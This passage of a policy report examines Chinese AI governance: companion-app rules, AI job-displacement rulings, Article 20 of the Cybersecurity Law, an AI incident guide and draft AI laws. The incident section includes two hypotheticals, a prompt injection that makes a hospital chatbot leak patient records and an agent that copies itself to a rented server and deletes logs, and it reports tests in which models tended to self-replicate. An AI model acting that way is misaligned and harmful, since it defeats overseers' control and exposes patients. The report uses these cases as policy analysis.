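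The usual reply is that technical standards can supply the detail later. Hong Yanqing, a cybersecurity scholar and TC260 member, has proposed a test for emotional interaction that a system would meet by satisfying any two of three criteria: it actively recognises emotions, the results affect its answers, and it shows a "structured empathetic style".

It can be hard to tell whether the rules cover a product such as a homework tutor. A tutor that recognises a pupil's frustration and switches to a simpler explanation meets two criteria, because it has detected an emotion and changed its answer, though few people would call it a companion. The final text would probably still exempt it because the interaction isn't sustained emotional support. If the pupil starts telling the tutor about her loneliness every evening, the exemption becomes doubtful, and the provider may not notice the change.

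Standards could eventually settle such cases, but companies had to decide in July. The Straits Times' *ByteDance, Alibaba pull AI companions as Beijing tightens rules* notes that some companies warn that rigid rules could impede innovation. Here the vague wording seems to have been at least as much of a problem, since removing a popular feature was safer than guessing what the rules allowed.

### Are users better off?

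The early evidence on users' welfare is anecdotal, and much of it concerns the shutdowns more than the safeguards. Li Linlin, a 24-year-old who had exchanged about 700,000 words with her AI boyfriend over two years, told Fu that she cried for days after losing him. Other users tried to rebuild their companions by uploading old chats to different apps, or urged people to phone the authorities in protest. On RedNote, some mourned characters they had modelled on dead relatives. Some parents of young children, however, were relieved.

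Distress after a sudden loss shows that the attachment was strong, which is partly what worried the regulators, but the distress may fade and can't settle the question. The companions may also have done some good. Song Wenxin, a 22-year-old designer, told Fu that AI had helped her when she moved to Chengdu for her first job and had no friends her own age there. Just Security cites research finding that even brief exchanges with a chatbot can ease loneliness, especially among the most isolated older adults. If so, withdrawing companions may harm the loneliest users most.

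A better answer would need data on loneliness, time spent and crises from before and after July, including for users who moved to smaller apps with weaker safeguards. Providers' security assessments must cover usage time, users' ages, crisis response and complaints. Provincial officials should therefore have some of this information, but the measures don't require anyone to publish it.

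## Jobs lost to AI

TC260's framework of September 2025 warned about both emotional dependence on AI and falling demand for traditional labour. Seven months later China had a binding rule on emotional dependence, but by December 2026 it still had none on falling demand for labour, despite a series of policy documents. General labour law gives some protection to workers dismissed because of AI, and several have won compensation under it.

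### What the government has ordered

The State Council's "AI+" opinions of August 2025 told officials to "strengthen employment risk assessments for AI applications" and steer innovation toward creating jobs, according to the legal affairs site Lawfare. Geopolitechs' *China will release policy document* reports that Hunan province included similar language in its own plan that October. In January 2026 the labour ministry promised a dedicated document on AI and jobs (Xinhua, *China to unveil policy to address AI's impact on jobs*, 2026).

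In June the State Council issued its employment plan for 2026 to 2030, which orders research into monitoring and early-warning systems for AI's effect on jobs, according to The Next Web's *China’s new five-year plan makes tracking AI’s hit to jobs*. The plan's bottom line is to avoid the risk of mass unemployment, so the concern is partly about social stability. In July four ministries called for faster work on a system to assess AI's impact on employment, etnet reports.

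The main document is a set of opinions that the State Council's General Office (2026) signed on 16 October and published a week later. It contains 18 tasks, and four measures within them bear most directly on people who might lose their jobs:

- Officials should be cautious about the scope and pace of AI adoption in labour-intensive industries, and give priority to dangerous jobs and those with too few workers.
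- The government "encourages" companies to explore an "unemployment buffer period", in which they would warn affected workers in advance and help them move to other work.
- Reviewers should assess the employment risk of certain AI projects.
- Local authorities should offer eligible displaced workers career guidance, training, job recommendations and help with starting a business.

The opinions encourage (鼓励) companies to explore a buffer period, but set no length for it and no penalty for a company that gives no warning. Press accounts have overstated this provision. For example, *AI搶飯碗！陸開發AI新職缺 管控失業*, from Taiwan's 聯合新聞網, reports that the document requires companies to explore a buffer period.

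The risk assessment is potentially stronger because it comes before anyone loses a job. It applies most clearly to projects in fields with market-access rules, where officials already review an application. If a city had to approve a large fleet of driverless taxis, for example, reviewers would also consider the effect on drivers. For other projects, the opinions call only for an assessment that suits the circumstances, so an online retailer replacing its customer service staff might never face one. Even where an assessment finds a serious risk, the opinions call for departments to arrange support for the workers, without instructing reviewers to reject the project.

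In early November an official at the NDRC, China's economic planning agency, said the country would monitor job displacement and protect affected workers. *China prepares AI safety rules spanning development to deployment* (2026), a summary by the news aggregator AiSeek, mentions no specific programme, budget or date. The remarks appear to restate the October opinions, which already call for a special survey of AI's effects on employment, data sharing between departments and contingency plans for large job losses.

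Zhang Dandan, an economist at Peking University, says in a China Daily report relayed by the Egyptian outlet Elbalad that the October document marks an important change in policy. Instead of letting technology advance and leaving the labour market to adjust, the government will coordinate the two from the start. This fairly describes what officials now have to plan for. It is less accurate about companies, which can still automate as fast as they like if they respect existing labour law.

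### Three disputes over dismissal

Employers in these disputes have relied on Article 40(3) of the Labour Contract Law, which allows dismissal if the objective circumstances behind the contract have changed so greatly that neither side can carry it out, and if the two sides have failed to agree on new terms. The employer gives 30 days' notice or an extra month's pay, plus severance of roughly one month's pay per year of service. Lawyers call the total "n+1". If the dismissal is unlawful, the worker can claim twice the severance, or "2n".

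The best-documented case comes from Hangzhou, where a financial technology company employed a man surnamed Zhou to check an AI model's answers to users. In January 2025 the company proposed to demote him and cut his monthly pay from 25,000 to 15,000 yuan, and it dismissed him when he refused. The Hangzhou government's *Chinese court defends labor rights in new AI-replacement case* (2026) reports that the company cited restructuring and offered him 311,695 yuan.

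Zhou learned only when he went to arbitration that AI was the reason for his dismissal, according to *「負責AI的主管被AI幹掉了」 杭州公司裁員 法院這樣判* in 世界新聞網, a Chinese-language newspaper in the United States. The company then argued that AI's impact was a major change under Article 40(3). It lost in arbitration and before a district court, which found that the company had relied mainly on oral statements and had not produced its restructuring plan or evidence of how AI had replaced the post. The Hangzhou Intermediate People's Court upheld the judgment in April 2026.

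The higher court also rejected the grounds for dismissal, saying in a statement that they were not "negative circumstances such as business downsizing or operational difficulties" (Michigan Public, *A tech worker in China is laid off and replaced by AI*, 2026). Shi Guoqiang, a judge on the case, said a post with such a large pay cut was not a reasonable offer (etnet).

The courts awarded Zhou 261,695 yuan for the dismissal. That was on top of the n+1 payment, as the figures show:

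- n+1 = 311,695 yuan, so with an extra month of 25,000 yuan, n = 286,695 yuan
- 2n = 573,390 yuan
- 573,390 − 311,695 = 261,695 yuan

The second case concerns a graphic designer in Guangzhou surnamed Wei. After more than three years, his employer abolished his post, claiming that AI could do the work, and created a new one for designers who handle whole projects. The company paid about 41,000 yuan in severance and notice pay. The courts ordered it to pay more than 35,000 yuan extra, according to *公司以“AI替岗”裁员违法吗* (2026), a Workers' Daily report.

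The company said it had offered Wei the new post orally but had no proof. Chen Shiyuan, a judge at the Guangzhou Intermediate People's Court, explained that the new post showed the company still needed designers. The court saw the restructuring as an ordinary business decision, and the company hadn't shown that training or a transfer would have failed. Chen cited Article 26 of the older Labour Law, which contains the same ground for dismissal.

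In Beijing, a worker surnamed Liu had been at a technology company for 15 years and collected map data by hand. In 2024 the company switched to automated collection and closed his whole department. Caixin Global's *Chinese courts rule companies cannot fire workers simply to replace them* (2026) reports that Liu won compensation because the switch was a deliberate choice, not an unforeseeable event. In one way this result is stronger for workers than the other two, because Liu's job really had disappeared. The Beijing labour arbitration authority was among the first to publish this reasoning, in its representative cases for 2025.

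### How far the rulings reach

In these decisions, the judges and arbitrators applied a general test of when an employer may end a contract and did not create a rule about AI. They could have reached the same result if the company had introduced ordinary software or moved the work to a cheaper city. Such disputes also predate chatbots. In 2017 a Shanghai department store dismissed a data analyst after an automated system took over the job he had held for 13 years, and the dispute attracted wide attention.

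The rulings don't ban replacing people with AI either. A company can negotiate a departure, offer a reasonable transfer, or dismiss the worker unlawfully and pay. Zhou's total of 573,390 yuan equals about 23 months of his old salary, so the company would recover it in less than two years if the AI system cost almost nothing to run. The extra cost of losing the case was about ten and a half months' pay, which may deter a small firm but probably not a large one that expects lasting savings.

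Mass layoffs fall under a different rule, Article 41 of the Labour Contract Law. It allows them after "major technological innovation" if an employer has changed workers' contracts and still needs to cut at least 20 jobs or a tenth of its staff. The employer must explain the situation to the union or all staff 30 days beforehand and report its plan to the labour authorities. None of the three published disputes involved the question of whether adopting AI counts as such innovation. If it does, a company that automates a whole call centre could have a better legal argument than one that replaces a single supervisor.

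The protection could also weaken as AI improves. Chen said that replacement by AI might count as a major change if, in a particular industry and job, it were irresistible, unforeseeable and beyond the employer's reasonable control. According to 世界新聞網's *杭男因「AI替崗」被炒 法院認定公司違規須賠26萬元*, the Hangzhou court thought AI had not yet reached the point of substantially replacing workers' jobs, which an employer in 2028 might contest. The argument that the company chose to adopt AI should last longer, because it doesn't depend on how capable AI is.

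Chinese courts are not bound by precedent the way English or American courts are, although Caixin's summary calls the Hangzhou decision a key precedent. The Supreme People's Court issues a limited number of "guiding cases", which lower courts should refer to when deciding similar disputes. The Hangzhou court published Zhou's case as a "typical case", a much more common category without that status. Courts and arbitrators elsewhere are free to follow or ignore its reasoning. District courts in Hangzhou have more reason to follow it, because the same intermediate court hears appeals from them.

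Employers can still treat the published cases as a warning. The Hangzhou court advised companies to consider training first, avoid large pay cuts, and compensate workers for extra commuting or housing costs after a transfer. It received 12,359 new labour disputes across the city in 2025, about 62% more than the year before. The court said disputes involving AI and big data were increasing, but the total covers every kind of labour dispute, so it can't show how many people lost their jobs to AI.

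### Protecting jobs while speeding up adoption

China aims for agents and similar applications to reach more than 70% adoption by 2027 and 90% by 2030, targets much more precise than its employment protections. By the end of 2025, over 30% of manufacturers with annual revenue of at least 20 million yuan had deployed AI, according to official figures reported by the Bulgarian newspaper 24 Chasa. This suggests that many factories have yet to start, but the figure isn't comparable with the targets, so it doesn't show how far adoption has to go to meet them.

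The October opinions themselves promote faster adoption of AI. They direct officials to lower the barriers to AI for small firms, and their first four tasks are about creating jobs through AI, including new occupations such as "AI trainer". The labour ministries' July document similarly sets a goal of about 50 valuable uses of AI in their own field by 2027. There is no matching target for how many displaced workers should find new jobs, or how quickly.

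These aims may be compatible if AI creates enough work. But Cai Fang, a prominent labour economist at the Chinese Academy of Social Sciences, warns in *引领人工智能创造更多更高质量就业* (2025) that new jobs may be fewer than the lost ones and arrive later. Even if enough appear, they may not go to the people who lost the old ones. A 50-year-old call centre worker, for example, is unlikely to become an AI engineer. This is a reason to judge the policy by what happens to displaced workers rather than by total employment.

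### What is known about the effect on jobs

The best Chinese evidence concerns hiring. In *人工智能、人力资本结构与灵活用工*, Liu Hang, Zhang Haotian and Tian Xuan used language-processing software to identify flexible jobs in online job advertisements from 2014 to 2024, and compared companies by their exposure to AI. When exposure rose by one standard deviation, the flexible share of a company's hiring demand rose by 1.13 percentage points.

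The study also suggests that AI makes some tasks simpler and more standard, which leads companies to advertise fewer full-time jobs and more flexible ones for people with less education and experience. Those workers may still find work, but on less secure terms.

The result is decent evidence that the kinds of jobs on offer changed, but weak evidence about total job losses. Job advertisements show what employers want but don't record whom they hire or dismiss. Exposure to AI is different from use of it, and the data end before agents spread widely in 2026.

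Jia Peng and Du Yang (2024), in *人工智能对劳动力市场的影响*, used a survey of urban workers to estimate whom AI affects most. They found the largest impact among professional and technical staff and a smaller one among factory workers. They also thought a significant short-term effect on overall employment unlikely, but that forecast is now old by the standards of AI. If their findings about occupations are right, the October opinions' caution about labour-intensive industries may not cover many of the people at risk, though robots could still threaten factory jobs.

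Official unemployment figures don't show whether AI is causing job losses. In September 2026 the urban rate was 5.2%, while the rate for people aged 16 to 24, excluding students, was 18%, up 0.3 percentage points on a year earlier. Cities added 10.52 million jobs in the first nine months of the year, according to Lianhe Zaobao. A weak economy could explain high youth unemployment without AI, and new jobs could hide losses in particular occupations.

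*人工智能技术进步如何影响不平等*, a review by Li Lixing and Wang Anqi (2026), identifies the main research gaps as a lack of good measures of which companies actually use AI, and too little work on flexible employment and on young people in entry-level jobs. The gap on young people also matters for the law, because a graduate who was never hired cannot challenge a dismissal.

### Which protections exist

| Type of measure | Position by December 2026 | Force |
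|---|---|---|
| Monitoring | Ordered, with surveys and early warning planned | Instructions to officials |
| Retraining and job support | Part of the October opinions | Instructions to officials, with eligibility limits |
| Advance notice of AI adoption | "Unemployment buffer period" | Voluntary for companies |
| Limits on dismissal | General labour law | Binding, through arbitration and courts |
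| Duties on AI developers to prevent job losses | None identified | None |

Monitoring could eventually lead to stronger measures, since officials can't target help without knowing who needs it. But an early-warning system gives workers nothing they can enforce. Unemployment insurance is more concrete. Under the October opinions, officials are to pay it promptly and in full, but only to insured workers who already qualify.

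Several proposals would go further. Wang Qian, a labour law scholar at Shanghai University of Political Science and Law, wants companies to report on the likely effects of a major AI deployment before it begins, and to consult the union. In 2026, a deputy to the national legislature proposed similar reports, modelled on environmental impact assessments. They would list the affected jobs, the timetable and the plans for staff. In 2025, Liu Qingfeng, the founder of the AI company iFlytek, proposed a special insurance fund for unemployment caused by AI.

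These proposals mostly put the burden on employers or the state. Cai also proposes that law and policy steer AI innovators away from aiming to replace labour. This is harder to turn into a duty, because the developer of a general-purpose model can't know whether a customer will use it to help an accountant or replace one. The employer makes that decision and knows which jobs are at risk, so a compulsory notice period would be easier to enforce and would give workers time to prepare.

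## The Cybersecurity Law, emergency planning and a possible AI law

A statute would make it easier to enforce a compulsory notice period for workers and most duties that might be placed on developers of dangerous models. By December 2026 China had added AI to its Cybersecurity Law, but the added text places no new requirements on companies that build AI. A general AI law had been planned for more than three years, but no government bill had appeared.

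### Article 20 of the Cybersecurity Law

On 28 October 2025, the Standing Committee of the National People's Congress revised the 2017 Cybersecurity Law for the first time. The changes, which took effect on 1 January 2026, include a new Article 20 on AI. Before the revision passed, a spokesperson for the legislature described the article as a provision on AI's safe and sound development, according to Xinhua's *Draft law amendment highlights AI safety, development* (2025).

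Under the first paragraph of the Cybersecurity Law's article on AI, the state supports research on AI theory and algorithms, builds up training data and computing power, improves ethical norms, "strengthens risk monitoring and assessment and security supervision", and promotes the use of AI (translated in Cowhig, 2026, *Safeguarding the Sound Development of Artificial Intelligence Through Rule of Law*). The rest of the article encourages the use of AI and similar technology to manage cybersecurity.

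These are all tasks for the state. The article doesn't require developers to test, report or withhold anything, so a company can't violate it. The newsletter AI Safety in China adds that the article is in the law's chapter on support and promotion, which sets out general government tasks, and that it names no specific AI risk. It doesn't mention the use of AI for cyberattacks, which is an odd omission in a cybersecurity law. The newsletter interprets the article as a policy signal, and as a sign that China prefers adding AI provisions to existing laws over passing a separate AI law.

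Zou Xuegeng, a law scholar at China University of Political Science and Law, is more positive. In the Guangming Daily article that Cowhig translated, he argues that the clause puts into statute principles previously scattered across agency rules. This statutory backing may give the CAC firmer grounds for imposing new duties on companies, such as tests for loss of control, but such general wording probably would not support anything so specific and expensive. The CAC had also issued AI rules for years without the clause.

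The same amendment revised the law's penalties. An AI company that neglects ordinary network security can face them like any other company, but Article 20 imposes no duty that a company could be penalized for breaching.

### The guide to AI incidents

China's national emergency plan, revised in February 2025, covers disasters of every kind and mentions AI safety only briefly. At the Politburo study session that April, Xi called for emergency management of AI. The most detailed result so far is a practice guide that TC260 published on 22 September 2025. It is voluntary and closely follows China's existing procedures for cybersecurity incidents.

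AI Safety in China describes three types of incident:

- **Content:** harmful and illegal information as existing AI standards define it, including cases where an AI system shares hacking or data theft techniques.
- **Data:** leaks, tampering, and the poisoning of training data.
- **Cyberattack:** tampering with a model, or flooding a service with traffic until it fails.

An incident's grade depends on how important the affected service or data is, how much business is lost, and how much society is harmed. Level 1, "especially major", includes large-scale AI misinformation that threatens national security. Level 2, "major", includes mass leaks of sensitive personal data. Levels 3 and 4 cover significant and general incidents.

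The AI service provider responds first. It should already have a response team, a plan for escalating problems, regular drills and automatic monitoring of the model's inputs and outputs. When an incident occurs, the team classifies it, contains it (for example, by suspending the service or retraining the model) and notifies regulators if it is significant. Afterwards, the company audits what happened and updates its plans.

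Suppose a company runs a medical chatbot for 40 hospitals. An attacker hides instructions in a document that the chatbot reads, and the chatbot sends out the records of 600,000 patients. The company would probably treat this as a data incident, even though an attack caused it. Three days without the chatbot might do the company rather little harm, but the harm to society is considerable because the data is highly sensitive and patients could become targets for fraud. This is close to the guide's example of a mass leak, so Level 2 seems right. The company would suspend the chatbot, block the attacker's route, report to the regulator and then add the attack to its tests.

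In the same week, the company discovers that an experimental agent has copied itself to a rented server and deleted the log entries. No patient data has leaked, every service is running, and nobody outside the company has noticed. None of the three types describes this well, since there was no attacker, and the event would rate low on all three measures of severity. The more alarming of the two events could therefore be graded Level 4, or not count as an incident at all.

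Some test evidence supports taking the second case seriously. AI Safety in China reports that Shanghai AI Lab put 21 models in situations that might tempt an agent to replicate itself, such as a cut in its computing resources. More than half showed a tendency to do so without control. The scenarios were artificial, and a tendency in a test is not the same as an escape, but an incident guide is supposed to prepare companies for things that haven't happened yet.

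The guide refers briefly to AI-driven cyberattacks but doesn't mention loss of control or other dangerous misuse. Its reporting channels could still be useful if TC260 added a fourth type of incident and graded it by the harm it could have caused as well as the harm it did. Experts close to the CAC have discussed far more ambitious plans. In November 2025 a committee of the World Internet Conference, which the CAC organises, proposed international emergency protocols for catastrophic risks, including suspending dangerous experiments and halting a model's deployment. AI Safety in China notes that official reports of the conference's main sessions didn't mention AI safety, so the idea seems to have had little political backing.

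### The legislative plans since 2023

The State Council first announced plans for an "AI law" in 2023. The national legislature's later plans were vaguer, and at the end of 2025 AI Safety in China judged that a comprehensive law was still under consideration but not urgent. Officials returned to the subject repeatedly in 2026:

| Date | Who | What they promised |
|---|---|---|
| March 2026 | Justice minister He Rong | To speed up research on legislation for AI and other fields |
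| May 2026 | Vice justice minister Wu Zeng | To treat comprehensive AI legislation as one of the year's priorities |
| 2026 work plan | State Council | To speed up comprehensive legislation for AI's healthy development |
| 31 July 2026 | NDRC spokesperson Jiang Yi | To speed up the legislative process for an AI law |
| 3 November 2026 | NDRC official Wang Ruomeng | To speed up "basic and comprehensive" AI legislation |

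Caixin reports the justice minister's promise, and Global Times' *China to speed up legislation on development of AI, low-altitude economy* reports her deputy's. The State Council's wording comes from a legal journal published by Jincheng Tongda & Neal, and Jiang's comes from a technology news report, IT之家's *国家发改委：将加快《人工智能法》立法进程* (2026).

Officials' language became firmer during the year, moving from talk of research to talk of the legislative process itself. They all promised to go faster, but none gave a date for a bill. A bill would then need time to go through the usual three rounds of deliberation. Meanwhile, some local legislatures are writing their own AI rules, which the state magazine Outlook, in *瞭望丨AI立法地方探路* (2026), presents as exploratory work for national safety regulation.

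### The scholars' drafts

China has no AI bill, but several groups of academics have drafted complete AI laws. Neither the State Council nor the legislature has to use these drafts. They matter because some of the academics who wrote them advise officials.

The first is a 2023 model law from a group at the Chinese Academy of Social Sciences led by the legal scholar Zhou Hui. DigiChina published an English version, *Artificial Intelligence Law, Model Law v. 1.0 (Expert Suggestion Draft)* (2023), and the group published a second version of the law in 2024. A group that included Zhang Linghan and Yang Jianjun released a rival draft in March 2024. The newest draft is from Zhejiang University, which released it on 24 September 2026, according to 红星新闻's *浙大版人工智能法专家建议稿发布* (2026). The drafters spent nearly half a year on it, and 红星新闻 reports that they cut it from 174 articles to 99.

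To control dangerous systems, the 2023 model law would require developers to get a permit for AI on a "negative list", with lighter requirements for other AI. The 2024 draft singles out "critical AI" for special attention, according to AGORA's *Artificial Intelligence Law of the People’s Republic of China (Scholars' Draft)* (2024). A permit is the stronger tool for frontier risk because officials can refuse it before anyone builds or releases the system. Its value would depend on whether the list covered models based on their capabilities, and whether officials could identify those capabilities in time.

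The Zhejiang draft starts from a different idea. Sun Xiaoxia, who spoke for it in October, traces AI's risks to a mismatch between a system's power to act, its intelligence and the task people give it. *中國人工智能立法* (2026), an essay in the Hong Kong journal Twenty-First Century, takes much the same view and argues that a law built around a list of risks treats all AI as alike despite differences in ability. That is a fair criticism of rules that apply the same public-opinion test to a chatbot and a pathogen design model. But the mismatch is hard to turn into a legal duty, because somebody would still have to measure it. Scholars who spoke to Caixin about the Zhejiang draft emphasised more practical matters, namely users' rights, duplicated compliance work, too many procedures before launch, and the burden on small firms.

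According to the translators' introduction to Zhang and Yang's *Artificial Intelligence Law of the People's Republic of China*, the 2024 draft specifies when developers, providers and users are liable for misuse. It would also let developers train on copyrighted material in most cases. The second version of the Academy's model law would excuse people who give away open-source code modules from liability if they clearly explain what the modules do and their risks.

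Courts have already adopted something similar. On 7 September 2026 the Supreme People's Court issued 24 opinions on AI disputes, its first document on the subject. According to the text in Mondaq's *中国最高法发布《涉人工智能纠纷案件意见》* (2026), judges should apply ordinary fault-based liability unless a law provides otherwise, and should consider how open and closed models differ in risk and in the developer's ability to control that risk. Someone who provides code modules free and discloses their functions and risks may get relief from liability.

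Under these opinions, judges also consider how autonomous the system was and what its developer did to prevent harm. A company that skipped obvious safety tests could lose a lawsuit even though no rule required the tests. If it refuses without good reason to hand over key electronic evidence, the court may presume that the evidence would have hurt its case. The risk of losing gives developers some incentive to be careful, but victims can sue only after they have been harmed, and only if they can identify whom to sue. That would be hard after an attack that used an anonymous copy of an open model.

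The drafters no longer defend a blanket exemption for open models. Zhou and Zhang co-wrote a 2025 article in Science with staff of Alibaba and DeepSeek. According to AI Safety in China's summary, they welcome the exemptions in Chinese rules for research and open-source releases, but call for "a more cautious approach" to frontier models because misuse of open ones could create extreme risks. They also want Chinese developers to offer more evidence that their safety measures work. The proposal is modest, but notable because staff of two major Chinese developers helped write it.

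### The announcement of 3 November

At a press conference on the five-year plan for 2026 to 2030, Wang Ruomeng, deputy head of the NDRC's department for innovation and high technology, promised to speed up basic and comprehensive AI legislation, according to Beijing Daily's *国家发展改革委：加快推进人工智能基础性综合性立法，明确合规边界* (2026). This legislation would form the main structure of AI law, its "four beams and eight pillars". Wang said there would also be separate legislation on data, computing power, algorithms and important uses of AI, as well as safety standards and ethical norms for the whole life cycle, from development to deployment.

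Much of the rest was meant to reassure companies. Wang mentioned transition periods, advice on compliance, lower costs and regulatory sandboxes. The government would also evaluate the rules periodically and change those that no longer fit.

Foreign reports made the announcement sound tougher than it does in the Chinese text. Báo Mới's *Trung Quốc dự định ban hành bộ tiêu chuẩn về quản lý AI*, a Vietnamese report, says developers must still disclose safety risks, incidents and vulnerabilities. The Chinese text says the government will "promote" (推动) such disclosure, which could range from imposing a legal duty to offering training. The South Korean broadcaster SBS, in *중, '통제 불능' 우려 확산에 AI 규제 강화*, connects the plans with worldwide fears of AI escaping control and cites a similar interpretation by Bloomberg. Those fears may well be part of the motive, but the harms Wang named in the Beijing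 Daily account are job losses, algorithmic discrimination, deepfakes, privacy leaks and emotional dependence. The account doesn't mention loss of control or weapons, so his remarks are better evidence of a turn toward societal harm than toward frontier risk.

Wang gave no timetable. Xinhua reported the NDRC's plans again on 12 November, but it wrote more about using AI in mines and emergency rescue than about governing AI, and it mentioned neither a bill nor a date. As of early December, neither a bill nor a set of life-cycle standards appears to have followed.

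A draft policy that the National Data Administration released for comment in late November shows that the older priorities persist. Under the draft, according to etnet, AI companies should take reasonable measures to avoid output that endangers national security, infringes privacy or copyright, or departs from "mainstream values". They should also set up emergency procedures and handle complaints. A company that has done this and met its legal duties could have its liability reduced or removed. Offering legal protection in return for precautions is a sensible model for frontier risk too, but the precautions in this draft mostly concern the content of a system's output and whose rights it infringes.

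### One law or many quick rules?

The main argument for separate rules is that they can be issued faster. The rules on AI companions took months, while the AI law has been in plans for more than three years. A statute can also become outdated as technology changes. One written in 2023 would probably have covered chatbots in detail but included little about agents. *Legal tools essential for AI regulation*, from People's Daily Online, quotes Yan Jun, a judge at the Beijing Internet Court, who calls seeking perfect rules at an early stage unrealistic and potentially stifling.

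Zhou Hui replies that the current mix of principles, sector rules and low-ranking regulations is weakly implemented, poorly coordinated and unclear about who has authority. In an essay covered by AI Safety in China, Zhou rejects the idea that China can develop AI first and regulate it later. Zhou also cites scientists' warnings about superintelligence and wants the State Council to have explicit power to suspend the development or deployment of specific high-risk technologies, under strict conditions to prevent abuse. No Chinese AI rule clearly gives officials that power over a model still in development.

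The limits on fines also support Zhou's side. A 2021 State Council notice generally limits fines in departmental rules to 100,000 yuan, or 200,000 yuan if a violation endangers life, health or financial security and causes harm. The maximum fines for AI companions are the same, and fines of this size would hardly deter a large developer from hiding a dangerous test result.

Frontier duties could have serious penalties without a new AI law. The planned mandatory standard on agents would carry penalties under existing law, and a State Council regulation could set larger fines than a department can. Only criminal penalties would require a statute.

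The two approaches are also easier to combine than the debate suggests. A short statute could require developers to test for severe risks, let officials stop a project, and set fines big enough to matter to a large company. Departments and TC260 could then revise the tests and thresholds as often as needed. Wang's plan is roughly similar, with a basic law, narrower legislation and regular reviews.

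Agreeing to have an AI law wouldn't settle what goes into it. When Yang, Zhang, Zhou and other scholars debated such a law in *人工智能法：必要性与可行性* (2024), the journal's editors wrote that the mainstream academic view favored faster legislation, but that the law's aims and specific rules were heavily disputed. By late 2025 Zhou conceded that lawyers didn't agree on whether China needed a comprehensive law at all. Some supporters mainly want simpler regulation, a theme of both the Science article and the Zhejiang draft. A law that did little more than merge overlapping filings would please companies but add almost no control over a dangerous model that its developer keeps in-house.

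## How experts explain the trend

Chinese officials and standards bodies write far more about frontier risk and societal harm than they did in 2023, but they have turned little of what they write about frontier risk into duties for developers. Experts mostly agree on this but disagree about why. Some think officials are truly concerned and are still working toward binding rules. Others think that "safety" mainly means political security, that officials haven't decided what to do, or that development and rivalry with the United States matter more to them.

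### A real concern that is moving into standards

Brian Tse, the head of Concordia AI, told Reuters in September 2026 that Chinese and American experts "largely agree on AI risks" but frame and rank them differently, according to The Standard. Concordia argues in its annual report that Chinese concern has shifted from what AI systems can say to what they can do, as agents have spread. The Korea Times' *The art of not making an AI safety deal with China* (2026) cites Concordia's figure that China's monthly output of frontier safety papers rose by roughly 60% from June 2025 to April 2026.

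The best argument for this view is based on how China makes policy. Sheehan and Singer think the party hopes to develop AI quickly while managing its risks through standards and model tests, which experts can revise often. If so, a voluntary framework is a normal early stage, and the lack of a binding rule is weak evidence that the party is indifferent to those risks. They also suggest that the party has a reason to keep AI under human control even if it doesn't share Western values, because an AI that escaped human control would also escape the party's.

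However, they have reservations about the party's continued focus on content, and they think China's testing for frontier risks lags behind America's. This is consistent with Concordia's own finding that only five of ten leading Chinese developers reported safety results alongside any release over the past year.

Tse has unusually good access through TC260's working group. But Concordia promotes international cooperation on AI safety, and because it is based partly in Beijing, it has reasons to be tactful about the government.

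### Safety as political security

Alex Colville of the China Media Project thinks that "safety" in China still puts political security first, and he bases this view partly on who helps write the rules. Singer had seen a "surprising consensus" between the two countries in a safety pledge that 17 Chinese companies signed in December 2024. Colville replies that ten of those companies also had input into the 2025 chatbot standards, as did two scientists who had written a paper on international AI safety with Sheehan and Singer.

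This is good evidence that people who discuss catastrophic risk with foreigners also help to build the censorship system, but it doesn't show that their interest in catastrophic risk is insincere. Colville relies on published texts and chatbots' answers, which anyone can check. However, Colville wrote before the chatbot standard took effect in November 2025, and therefore before the later rules on AI companions and work on an agent standard.

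More recent support comes from the World AI Conference, an annual event in Shanghai. In *Reporting Back from WAIC 2026* (Graylin, Triolo and colleagues, 2026), Alvin Wang Graylin reports that contacts close to the regulators said "safety" in practice meant security and information control. Developers treated it as a compliance matter, and losing control of AI was largely absent from their priorities. Paul Triolo, who attended the same conference, thought that Chinese thinking on AI safety had changed in a major way.

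Triolo and Graylin may simply have listened to different people. Triolo writes mostly about safety institutes and researchers, while Graylin emphasises regulators and companies. Neither names most of his private sources. Triolo concedes there is little public evidence that Shanghai AI Lab, probably China's most capable tester, can demand access to other companies' models before release.

Lee (2026) argues in *Is China Having an AI Safety Debate?* that Americans debate safety versus speed, while the main debate in China is control versus speed. Lee places the Ministry of State Security and the CAC on the side of control and the NDRC and MIIT on the side of speed, but admits that the division is imperfect. In Lee's account, the people most worried about frontier risk have much less power than either camp. Lee works for the Special Competitive Studies Project, an American organisation concerned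 with technological competition.

### On the agenda but undecided

Sheehan was more cautious in May 2026, when he said in ChinaTalk's *Xi-Trump to talk AI Safety, Huh?* that Chinese officials had raised severe risk for discussion but hadn't made up their minds about it. People involved in version 2.0 of the AI Safety Governance Framework had told him much the same in September 2025. Their remarks are second-hand and anonymous, but they are the closest this debate has to direct evidence of what the drafters thought.

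Sheehan also sees AI policy repeating a pattern from the internet era, which he calls "control, harness, govern". Officials first controlled online speech, then promoted the internet across the economy, and only later dealt with its wider effects through laws on privacy and competition. For AI, he dates the control phase to 2021–2023. The AI+ campaign belongs to the "harness" phase, and the companion rules of April 2026 mark the start of the "govern" phase.

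The pattern explains the timing of the companion rules well, but the phases overlap more than it implies, since the 2022 algorithm rules already covered more than speech. It is also more informative about societal harm than about frontier risk, which has no close precedent in the history of the internet.

Content rules may have slowed work on frontier risks. Sheehan says Chinese developers test for these risks far less than American developers do, because they already have so many compliance duties that they don't add voluntary tests.

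More speculatively, Sheehan suggests that weapons risks have received relatively little attention because Chinese leaders worry less than American ones about foreign terrorists. Julian Gewirtz, a former senior director for China at the US National Security Council, called this "a bad take" in the same conversation. He thinks Xi's government plans obsessively for the worst, and he attributes its relative lack of concern to assumptions, which may be changing, about what AI adds to existing dangers.

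Some Chinese scholars already take the threat of terrorists using AI seriously. In March 2026 Tsinghua University's Center for International Security and Strategy published six essays on the misuse of AI by terrorists, criminals and other non-state actors, after talks with the Brookings Institution and the Centre for Humanitarian Dialogue. But Geopolitechs wrote in 2025 that academic debate had limited influence on policy, so the essays are weak evidence of what officials believe.

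### Development, diplomacy and rivalry

A fourth group of explanations gives more weight to China's other aims. Yu Xiaohui, the president of CAICT, wrote in the party journal Qiushi in May 2026 that faster AI development was a strategic question for China. Yu's institute runs some of the country's main safety tests, so this priority isn't confined to the economic ministries.

Kendra Schaefer of the consultancy Trivium China argues that Beijing cares more about long-term development and social stability than about being first to build the most advanced model. This would explain why officials both tighten rules and defend open-weight models. In Trivium China Podcast's *China Isn't Ignoring AI risk. It's rejecting America's Version of It*, Schaefer says China takes AI risk seriously but rejects the idea that its own progress is the problem. About 70% of the derivative models on the model-sharing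 site Hugging Face use Chinese base models, so restricting open weights would reduce China's influence. Schaefer thinks a major security incident could change that calculation.

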